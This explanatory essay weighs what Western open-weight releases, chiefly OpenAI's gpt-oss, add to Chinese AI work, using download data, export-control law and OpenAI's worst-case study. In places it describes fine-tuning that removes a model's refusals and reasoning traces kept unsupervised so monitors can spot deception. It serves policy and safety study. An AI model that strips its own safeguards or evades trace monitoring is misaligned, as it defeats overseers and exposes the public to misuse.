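# What a Western open-weight AI release gives China once Chinese open models lead

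## Open-weight releases and the rise of Chinese models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Most of the best-known models are closed, including Anthropic's Claude and the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Several Western companies also publish open-weight models, which developers in rival states can easily download too. In the debate over these releases, the rival state is nearly always China.

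For some years, the worry was that American and European developers led, and that each open-weight release gave away part of that lead to Chinese developers who had nothing comparable. By the summer of 2025, Chinese companies were publishing open-weight models that matched or beat their Western counterparts on many tests. So when OpenAI released two open models called gpt-oss that August, it was no longer obvious what a Chinese laboratory would gain from them.

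### What a downloader gets

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights over enormous amounts of text until the model's answers are good. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights at a little over four bits each, so it takes up roughly sixty gigabytes and fits on a cheap external drive.

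Anyone with an open model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model on their own machines without an account or permission, and the developer does not see their questions. The developer of a closed model can log requests, refuse customers from a given country, or cut off a user whose activity looks suspicious.

Anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further, for a much shorter time, on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can specialize a general model in tax law or radar maintenance. It can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

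In distillation, the downloader collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains another model on them, leaving the original unchanged. A reasoning model's outputs include reasoning traces, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. The owner of a closed model can hide these traces and limit how many answers each customer collects, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see the traces and collect as many answers as their hardware can generate.

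Finally, anyone who downloads the model can inspect it. The files show how many layers it has, how they connect and what kind of attention mechanism it uses (the part that relates each word to others in the text). An engineer can also record the network's internal activity as it works through a problem.

Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data and training code. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include them, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert treats open-weight and open-source releases as ends of a spectrum. The chip maker Nvidia falls between them because it publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. A rival that has only the weights gets a finished model and some strong hints about its design, but not the training recipe.

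Open weights also come with licences. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the licence notice. Some developers write their own terms instead. Lambert lists revenue thresholds, branding rules and bans on certain uses among these terms, and adds that few of them have come before a court.

A developer can do very little to undo an open-weight release. It can take down its own download page, but other people will already have copies, and a permissive licence lets them pass those copies on. Apache 2.0 describes its own grant of rights as irrevocable. Even if a user breaks the licence, the file still works. By contrast, the US government abruptly withdrew two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable and Mythos, in mid-2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model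 Kimi K3* (2026). No government could do that to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. China would therefore keep whatever it gained from a release, so the developer has to decide whether to publish based on what it knows beforehand.

### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters respectively, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

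Both models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). The larger model has 36 layers of 128 experts and uses four experts per layer for each token, so only about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters are used per token. This makes it fast and cheap to run. OpenAI also stored the weights in a compressed format, so the larger model fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can provide.

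OpenAI trained the open-weight models with methods close to those it had used for o4-mini, a closed reasoning model it was selling at the time. It first trained them on worked examples, then used a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever succeeded. OpenAI found that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini on core reasoning tests. The release therefore gave everyone access to the weights of a model close to a current commercial product, though OpenAI did not release the weights of stronger models, including o3.

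Users of gpt-oss can read its full reasoning traces, whereas OpenAI's closed reasoning models of the period showed only summaries. OpenAI also wrote that it had not directly supervised the traces, meaning that it had not trained the models to make their reasoning look acceptable. It did this for safety research, because traces without such training are more likely to reveal deception or misuse, and it hoped outsiders would use them to build monitoring tools. It warned developers against showing raw traces to ordinary users because the traces may contain invented or harmful material. Anyone distilling the model can also use the traces as training text without further preparation.

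OpenAI did not release the training data, which it described in one sentence as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It did publish the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and sample code for running the models.

Before the release, OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger model could become if an attacker modified it. It fine-tuned copies on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, but even these did not reach the level that its internal risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes as "high" capability. That threshold concerns absolute risk, the danger a model poses by itself, so the result does not show how much the model would add to what a foreign laboratory already has.

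OpenAI's announcement gives several reasons for publishing. Open models complement the ones OpenAI hosts and give developers more choice over cost and speed. They also support research and help organisations that lack the money for proprietary systems or need to keep their data on their own premises. The last reason is political. Wide access to capable models made in the United States, the announcement says, "helps expand democratic AI rails". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss* reported similar language from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The announcement never mentions China, but it's hard to read "democratic" as referring to anything else. The concern is whose models the rest of the world builds on, and the announcement doesn't discuss what Chinese engineers might learn from the files.

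### How the lead changed hands

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese developers used Western open-weight models more than Western developers used Chinese ones. Meta, the owner of Facebook, began publishing its Llama models in February 2023, and some Chinese developers built on them instead of starting from scratch. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released a model that was still based on Llama but had been trained on R1's outputs.

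In the timeline from Lambert's lecture, all the entries for 2023 come from Meta and the French company Mistral. After Llama 3.1 in July 2024, every entry up to the autumn of 2026 is Chinese except one Western model, gpt-oss.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open weights, and assigned each to China, the United States or Europe according to its developer's headquarters. In March 2025 American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025, which the report's chart marks as August. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. China's lead over the United States had grown from 23 million to 428 million in about seven months.

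The crossing came a few days before gpt-oss appeared, so OpenAI was publishing into a field where Chinese models were already the most downloaded.

These figures count any request to the servers that hold a model's files as a "download". For the period up to 10 July 2025, they rely on monthly histories that Hugging Face provided for six leading developers, from which the researchers filtered out abnormal spikes. Since then, the researchers' own program has recorded the running totals of all public models every day, and from August 2025 they added the monthly increases without filtering. The figures show Chinese models taking the lead in the same weeks that the method changed, so the exact date deserves little weight. The researchers collected the data as part of a campaign for more American investment in open models.

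The direction of the change is much better supported, because it also appears in other counts. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports Hugging Face's own figure from spring 2026, which put Chinese models at 41% of downloads on the platform, ahead of American ones. Lambert and Brand's totals imply a larger share, 56%, but their count covers selected language models from three regions, while the platform's covers far more. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Among the leading open models there, the Chinese share of text processed rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in fourteen months.

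These figures measure adoption, which is a poor guide to capability. They exclude downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. An automated software test that fetches a small model every night adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a giant model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. As a result, small models dominate the counts. In Lambert and Brand's data, models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, which covers the whole platform, found that among models of known size, those under one billion parameters had 83% of all downloads and those over 100 billion had 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

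The Chinese lead in downloads also comes largely from one company. Alibaba's Qwen family, which comes in many sizes including very small ones, accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Without Qwen, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. By May 2026, the smaller gpt-oss model had 68 million downloads and the larger had 38 million, each the highest in its size class, even though Chinese rivals had matched or beaten them on many tests from the start.

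On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, with the arrival of DeepSeek V3. Chinese models took the lead in downloads seven months after this lead in capability. Download counts establish that Chinese models are heavily used worldwide, but they do not show where downloaders live, so they are little help in estimating how many Chinese laboratories were using American models.

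By 2026 the borrowing had partly reversed. Hugging Face found that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters released by American organisations in the first seven months of the year were adapted from Chinese models, 华尔街见闻 reported. Some were fine-tuned, but others were only compressed or converted for particular chips, so the finding is stronger evidence of dependence on Chinese weights than of a shortage of American skill. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that even Nvidia's Nemotron models have relied heavily on DeepSeek's models in their training.

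### The leading open models in late 2026

Chinese developers still held the top places in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. According to The Straits Times, Moonshot described it as the world's largest open-weight system and close in performance to Anthropic's Fable. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same model after much more reinforcement learning, and in early November it put the weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

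*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the new model outscored every open rival and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding work, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 66.4%.

The model it displaced at the top of the open ranking, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the phone maker Xiaomi, was also Chinese. DeepSeek's newest family began in September with V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced as the smallest of the line, at 552 billion parameters. An improved version followed in October under the permissive MIT licence. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in late summer. Alibaba's most popular recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, is tiny by comparison, which is part of its appeal.

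Western companies have started publishing large open models again. Brand and Lambert judged Beam 1.0, a 501-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Reflection, the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, though not the smartest open model available. Nvidia updated its mid-sized Nemotron 3.5 Super. Meta, which had fallen out of contention after Llama 4, returned with the Muse family, some of it under restrictive terms. In *Podcast #21*, recorded at the start of December, Lambert and Brand (2026) discussed two other new models, Amazon's Ergo and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small.

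gpt-oss-120b needs only one GPU, but Kimi K3, stored at the same precision, would take up about 1.5 terabytes and need nearly twenty of the same GPUs. A Chinese university group with a single machine may therefore be able to download the country's best model but not run it.

China's lead is also limited to open models. The best open models are two to five months behind closed models with similar scores, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). The gap is much wider in some areas. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, while most of the open models scored under 10%. If an American company published the weights of a model like GPT-6 Astra, Chinese scientists would gain capabilities they could not get from Chinese open models.

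## The argument and the conditions it needs

The argument that a Western release gives China little is roughly that a Chinese laboratory can already use Chinese models that do everything the new Western model does, at least as well and at a price it can afford. Downloading the Western model would therefore give it no new ability. The release may matter to other people, but it would not speed up China's AI progress.

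This claim is about marginal acceleration, meaning how much sooner or better China's AI work goes because of one particular release. Someone can accept it and still think the model is dangerous. It also differs from the more familiar complaint that restrictions would hurt American companies. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in July 2026 asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". A signatory could believe that China gains quite a lot from American open models and still think restrictions would be worse.

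In discussions of gpt-oss, people mostly made the argument in pieces. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected Chinese companies to build on the models and relayed similar forecasts from two AI systems. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that one of those systems seemed unaware of Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, and that Chinese laboratories already distilled their own large reasoning models as standard practice. This reply comes close to the full argument because it covers both China's comparable models and its own source of training text.

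Other versions of the argument concerned misuse. OpenAI concluded in its model card that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because existing ones came close to matching it. The risk researcher David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the release "unlikely to be marginally more useful than what is available". Neither was writing about Chinese laboratories. The reasoning fits misuse better, because someone planning an attack cares only about what a model can do, while a laboratory may also want to know how its developer built it.

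Some people also thought the gpt-oss models weren't much use. VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* quotes a pseudonymous DeepSeek enthusiast who predicted that "No good derivative models will be trained", and a co-founder of the open-model company Nous Research who called the release a "nothing burger". If nobody builds on the models, then Chinese developers won't be building on them either.

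A careful defender would compare the models use by use, and would count only Chinese models that the user can afford to run. They could add that their argument gets stronger over time, because the gpt-oss files don't improve after the download, while Chinese models do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that a new Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, matched the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8, meaning their ability to carry out long tasks with software tools. With GLM-5.2 available, gpt-oss was probably worth less to a Chinese laboratory than it had been ten months earlier.

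### The formula and its assumptions

Let W be the capability of the released model and B the rival's baseline, which is the capability of the best model a given actor in the rival state could use if the release had not happened. The value of the release to that actor is then

V = max(0, W − B)

The "max" means that V is the larger of W − B and zero. If the released model scores 80 and the baseline 70, the rival gains 10 points. If the released model scores 64, the difference is −6, but the rival loses nothing because it doesn't have to use the model. V falls to zero once B reaches W and stays there as B keeps rising.

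V is measured in points, but a policymaker would usually prefer months. Dividing V by the number of points the rival would gain each month without the release converts it to months. If the rival would gain two points a month, a ten-point gain from the release puts it five months ahead of where it would have been. At half a point a month, the same gain puts it twenty months ahead.

The formula is only right under five assumptions:

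1. Capability lies on a single scale, so one model is better than another or equal to it, and nothing else.
2. Models only substitute for each other. A laboratory that has both will use the better one and gets nothing extra from the other.
3. Every actor in the rival state can use the baseline model. In practice some lack the hardware to run it.
4. The rival learns nothing from the release except what the model can do. Its engineers pick up no design ideas and no useful training text.
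5. The release does not alter the baseline. Chinese companies go on building and publishing exactly what they would have built and published anyway.

If the formula gives zero, dropping any of these assumptions except the last can raise V or leave it at zero. It can't make V negative, because China can still ignore the file. Zero is therefore a minimum, and China's actual gain could be higher unless the assumptions hold or come close enough that breaking them adds little.

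Whether the baseline would stay unaltered is harder to predict. A strong Western release might push Chinese companies to publish better models sooner. It might also take users and income away from them, which could leave them behind where they would otherwise have been and make V negative. Mowshowitz worries that developers on each side could keep releasing models slightly better than whatever is already out.

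The rest of this section drops the single scale and then the assumption that models only substitute for each other, since simple arithmetic can handle both changes.

### More than one task

Most models are better than their rivals at some things and worse at others. To allow for this, give each task i its own pair of scores, W_i and B_i, and a weight a_i for how much the task matters, with the weights adding up to one. Then

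V = the sum over all tasks of a_i × max(0, W_i − B_i)

Because the rival can keep using its own model for tasks on which the released model is worse, the formula drops those tasks before adding up the rest.

Here is an invented example with three tasks of equal weight.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model | 70 | 60 | 40 | 56.7 |
| Released model | 64 | 54 | 50 | 56.0 |
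| Better of the two on each task | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60.0 |

The released model has a slightly worse average, so the one-scale formula gives zero. Compared task by task, the release adds nothing on the first two tasks and 10 points on the third. With equal weights, V is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 points, which is also the difference between 60.0 and 56.7. The third task is an unmatched capability, meaning that the release beats the rival's baseline on it, regardless of the averages.

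With the same tasks and weights, comparing averages can understate V but never overstate it, because averaging lets the released model's weak results cancel its strong ones. The two methods agree when one model is at least as good as the other on every task. An average is therefore a safe summary when the Chinese model wins on every task, but a poor one when the results are mixed.

The gain also depends on how much each task matters to the user. If the third task makes up 5% of what a company does, the release is worth half a point to it, while a military unit that needs only that task gains the full 10 points. Once the third task has more than 37.5% of the weight, the released model also has the higher average, so which model ranks first depends on whose purposes the analyst has in mind.

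It's also not obvious where one task ends and another begins, and two models with the same score on a test may solve different problems. Suppose the rival's model and the released model each solve 60 of 100 programming problems. If they solve the same 60, the release adds nothing. If they overlap on only 45, the release solves 15 that the rival's model can't. The overlap could be as low as 20, in which case the release adds 40. The rival needs some way to tell which answers are right, but it may have one, since programming problems often come with automatic checks.

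A single scale can also fail because it leaves out cost. After gpt-oss came out, Artificial Analysis placed gpt-oss-120b behind DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B on intelligence but noted its efficiency, as the technology blog Interconnected reported. The Chinese models appear to lead if the task is to answer hard questions, but the order could change if the task is to answer them quickly, for many users, on one GPU. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that users took up DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because these models were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, not because they were best at everything. Chinese users might adopt an American model for the same reasons. The formula could account for this by counting the same work on different hardware as different tasks.

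### Models that work together

So far the rival has picked one model or the other for each job. It could also use both on the same job. Write f(B) for what the rival can achieve with its own model, and f(B, W) for what it can achieve with both. Then

V = f(B, W) − f(B)

If the rival uses only the better of the two models, f(B, W) is max(B, W), and subtracting B gives the original formula. If the models are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful, the result is larger, and V can be positive even when the released model is worse at every task.

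In an invented code review example, the rival's model writes correct programs for 60 problems out of 100. The released model would solve only 55, all of which the rival's model can also solve. But the released model makes different mistakes, so when it reviews the rival's programs, it spots errors that the rival's model missed. The rival's model then fixes 12 more programs, bringing the total to 72.

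V may still be less than 12, because f(B) has to be the best the rival can do with its own model. If that model can fix 7 programs by reviewing its own work, f(B) is 67 and the release adds 5. The release adds nothing if the rival can get those 5 from a second Chinese model instead. With so many Chinese model families to choose from, this seems a serious limit on how much complementarity can add. The claim that no single Chinese model can do what these two do together is much weaker than the claim that no pair of Chinese models can.

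Benchmark tables help little in estimating f(B, W) because they nearly always report one model at a time. An experimenter would have to compare the rival's models with and without the release, on the same budget. The same question applies to training, since a laboratory can mix outputs from several models into its training data, and the mixture might work better than any one source. This is part of why Mowshowitz counted distillation as the main practical downside of gpt-oss.

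### Foreign availability

American export law has used similar reasoning for decades under the name "foreign availability". If a foreign buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere, blocking the sale of an American one loses the exporter business and denies the buyer very little.

Part 768 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out a procedure for this. According to the text on eCFR, the government's online edition, an exporter facing refusal of a licence can submit evidence that the item is available abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, assesses the evidence, and the Secretary of Commerce decides. If the claim succeeds, BIS approves the licence, but only for the items, countries and quantities in the claim. A separate kind of assessment can lead the department to drop the licence requirement. The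 list of "controlled countries" to which the stricter definitions apply includes China, though the list is dated and still includes Estonia and Romania.

A claim has to meet four criteria, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 768.6 Criteria*. The item must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality. The definitions on eCFR are more demanding than the names suggest:

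- An item is available in fact to a country if someone produces it there or the country can obtain it from a third country.
- A non-US source is a person outside the jurisdiction of the United States.
- Comparable quality means that the foreign item has the characteristics in the American control list and is alike in key respects. These include function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability and service life, along with anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.
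- Sufficient quantity, for a controlled country, is the amount that meets its military needs, so that American exports "would not make a significant contribution to its military potential".

The definition of sufficient quantity already depends on how much the American item would add to what the country can get otherwise.

Even when all four criteria are met, the President can keep a control in place on the ground that removing it would harm national security. He must then actively negotiate with the suppliers' governments to end the foreign availability. Such negotiations may work for machine tools, but they would be close to hopeless for open weights like Qwen's.

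Encryption software tested the idea in the 1990s. Washington treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. American software companies replied that foreign firms sold comparable products, so the controls gave those firms the market without keeping the technology from anyone. In November 1996, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, where a foreign-availability claim would normally have been possible. But the order stated that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that the government couldn't argue the facts in public without exposing classified information. Part 768 therefore exempts the transferred items from any mandatory foreign-availability review. Washington relaxed the controls substantially in January 2000.

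So the companies reasonably argued that similar products were already available abroad, and the government responded by preventing that argument from deciding the matter. Part of the disagreement was about what the controls were for. A handful of foreign products was enough to defeat the aim of denying foreigners any strong encryption, but the controls might still have slowed its spread into everyday software, because an American company could put encryption on millions of computers. People who disagree about gpt-oss may likewise have different harms in mind.

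The government controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value", according to a note still in the control list. This reasoning assumes that a rival learns nothing from a release except what the product can do. That was a fairly sensible assumption for encryption, because the algorithms were often already public. It is less obviously sensible for AI models, whose developers often keep their methods secret.

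### The AI Diffusion Rule's open-weight threshold

In January 2025 the US government applied a version of the formula to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. The rule was looser for companies based in the United States and eighteen partners, most of them close allies.

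BIS left open-weight models out of its controls. It knew of none above the 10^26 threshold, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and concluded that for now their benefits outweighed their risks. It also didn't control smaller models, reasoning that a control would be ineffective because they were already stored all over the world and "available from foreign sources".

BIS then exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, wherever that model came from. It reasoned that anyone who wanted to misuse AI could download the open model and would have no incentive to steal a weaker closed one. In the formula, W is the closed model, B is the best open-weight model, and BIS required no licence when W was below B. The comparison ran the other way from the gpt-oss argument, since the weights to be exported were closed and the baseline was open, but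 the logic is the same and needs the same assumptions.

The details are odd. The exemption covers a closed model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open one "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". BIS added that better algorithms should not lower this number once it was set. A licence was therefore necessary only above the higher of two lines:

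C ≥ max(10^26, C_open)

C is the number of operations in the closed model's training, and C_open is the number needed to match the best open model.

In January 2025 the second line was probably below 10^26 and had no effect, but it would rise as open models improved. An American company could have freed some of its own closed models from the licence requirement by publishing an open one that was as good. The release would raise B for everybody, which would change what counted as a sensitive export.

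Models trained with the same number of operations can differ in capability. BIS itself observed that proprietary algorithms let closed developers get more capability from the same computing power. A developer with better secret methods could therefore use fewer than C_open operations to train a model well ahead of every open one, and the exemption would cover it. But a company that trained a mediocre model inefficiently could still need a licence.

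An aggregate benchmark score also puts models on a single scale. In the invented example, it would rate the released model below the rival's, 56.0 against 56.7, and hide the released model's 10-point lead on the third task. GPT-6 Astra seems to be a similar real case. It scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, but far above most open models on scientific work. An official using an aggregate could conclude that GPT-6 Astra offered nothing beyond what anyone could already download, though its scientific results would give a chemist good reason to disagree.

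The rule's treatment of synthetic data is more careful. If more than a tenth of a new model's training uses unpublished text generated by one other model, the developer must count the operations spent generating that text. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it. BIS evidently thought a model could gain capability from another model's output. Leaving out the other model's training when its weights are public makes sense if everyone already has the model, but that doesn't establish whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

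The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule, which people often describe as rescinded, was still legally in effect on 12 May 2026, though nobody was enforcing it. The Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule removing parts of it for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew that final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

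A company that objected to the control on model weights could not have used Part 768 to challenge it. That procedure covers only national security controls, and BIS had classed this one under "regional stability", with an anti-terrorism control for a few countries. BIS chose on its own to include the foreign-availability reasoning in the Diffusion Rule.

### What a benchmark comparison leaves out

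This law doesn't govern whether OpenAI may publish a model. But the four criteria in Part 768 are a useful checklist for anyone claiming that a release adds nothing, because they require evidence that benchmark scores don't provide.

A score is evidence of performance, but comparable quality also includes function. OpenAI describes gpt-oss as text-only models that can search the web, run Python code and reason for longer or shorter as the user chooses. A Chinese model with the same score might lack some of these abilities, or might also read images. The criterion of technological approach is harder for the argument to meet, because two models can get identical results from different designs, and a Chinese engineer could learn something from the unfamiliar one. For a model, maintainability would include how easily a developer can fine-tune it and how good the supporting tools are.

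A model can exist in China without being available to everyone there. A company's unreleased internal model, for example, is part of only that company's baseline. Policy can also affect who has access to a model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging Chinese approach in which developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would go through security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. Under such a system, a Chinese university might keep its access or might wait months for a review to finish, and a benchmark table would look the same either way.

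Although software can be copied freely, the number of copies a laboratory can run depends on its hardware. With a thousand 80-gigabyte GPUs, it could run a thousand copies of gpt-oss-120b or about fifty of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is much the better model, but for a simple job with millions of users, the number of copies may determine what the laboratory can do. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders put China roughly two years behind the United States because of its shortage of computing power, so small, efficient models should be worth more there than their scores suggest. But China now has plenty of small models, including Qwen3.8-27B. A Western model should therefore be compared with the best Chinese model that runs on the same hardware at the same speed, which may not be the highest-ranked one.

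A Chinese company meets the requirement of a non-US source even if it trained its model on American chips or started from American weights. According to the eCFR section on submissions, the evidence for a claim can include the value of American-controlled parts in the foreign product. For AI models, that would mean examining how the Chinese model was developed. If it draws heavily on earlier American releases, "they already have this" may be true of the latest release but misleading about the whole series of releases.

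Under the same section, manufacturers' catalogues, maintenance manuals, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness depositions count as supporting evidence. The closest equivalents here are Chinese technical reports and records of which models Chinese developers build on. If laboratories with free access to Qwen and DeepSeek still chose gpt-oss for a job, that would be fairly good evidence that their baseline for that job was lower than one would infer from the benchmarks.

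The US government has taken a step towards gathering this kind of evidence. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended in a 2024 report on open-weight models that officials track the difference in capabilities between open and proprietary models. The Diffusion Rule cites that report. Tracking this difference would show how far an open release trails the best closed systems. To know what the release gives China, officials would also have to track the best models, open or closed, that particular Chinese users can get.

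## How closely Chinese models matched gpt-oss

If Chinese laboratories already had models as good as gpt-oss in August 2025, the release gave them little they could use. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which tested gpt-oss against three Chinese open-weight models before releasing it. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it compared the models on dangerous biology, which is a small part of what a Chinese laboratory would want from a model. Other testers have compared gpt-oss with Chinese models on programming, mathematics, science and hacking.

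### OpenAI's worst-case study

Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools to stop the model from refusing harmful requests and to improve its performance in biology and hacking. OpenAI has not released the resulting models.

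The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but could not train a model of the same quality from scratch. Moonshot and DeepSeek do train such models from scratch, so they are not the kind of actor the team studied.

Nobody can recall an open model, so the team gave "differential harm" more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. Differential harm is the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. The comparison is the same as in the argument about China, but for misuse: gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning against the best other model an attacker could get.

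For the baseline, the team tested DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that apparently runs on R1, to estimate how much R1 would gain from web search. Among closed models, it used a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Until then, OpenAI had mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528. Its conclusion that gpt-oss added little to open models' biological abilities rested largely on comparisons with the two newer models. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss two months earlier, its case for that conclusion would have been weaker. Chinese models had reached parity in biology only a few weeks before gpt-oss came out.

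### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. The last column compares the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with the Chinese models, which had no such training.

| Test | What a model has to do | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 |
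| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers to questions about biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three Chinese models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose mistakes in procedures that are not available online | Ahead of the Chinese models by a statistically significant margin |

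Fine-tuned gpt-oss was the strongest open-weight model overall, though mostly by small margins. The fairest comparison with the Chinese models is the version OpenAI published, tested without web search. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near that version's level.

The exception is TroubleshootingBench, a test OpenAI built for the study. OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used, and kept 52 of those procedures. The scientists then introduced a mistake into each one and described how the experiment failed. The original gpt-oss also beat the Chinese models on this test, so the fine-tuned version's lead can't come entirely from the malicious fine-tuning.

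gpt-oss seems to have been better at this particular kind of laboratory reasoning. The Chinese models may instead have seen the published procedures behind older tests and lost this advantage on new ones, but that seems less likely because Kimi K2 kept up on the Tacit Knowledge questions, which were also unpublished. gpt-oss still wasn't very good at this kind of reasoning. Every model, including o3, scored below 36.4%, the level OpenAI took from the 80th percentile of its human experts. The team's version of the test also had only 52 questions, so each one is worth nearly two percentage points.

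SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. This lead is modest for tests of this size. One test had 101 questions, so a score of 50% on it has a standard error of about five points. Averaging over four tests reduces this error, but OpenAI noted that the browsing set-up for R1-0528 added some uncertainty.

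SecureBio's analysis ended before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it covers only the weaker Chinese baseline. OpenAI later ran its own comparison and found the two newer models "competitive" with the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss on biosecurity tests. OpenAI is the only source for that result, and it had an interest in finding that the Chinese models had caught up, since this supported its decision to publish gpt-oss.

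### An uneven comparison

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology but not the Chinese models, because they lacked the capacity to repeat the training on each one. In most comparisons they also gave gpt-oss web search, which the Chinese models usually did not have. They acknowledge that they are underestimating how dangerous the Chinese models could become.

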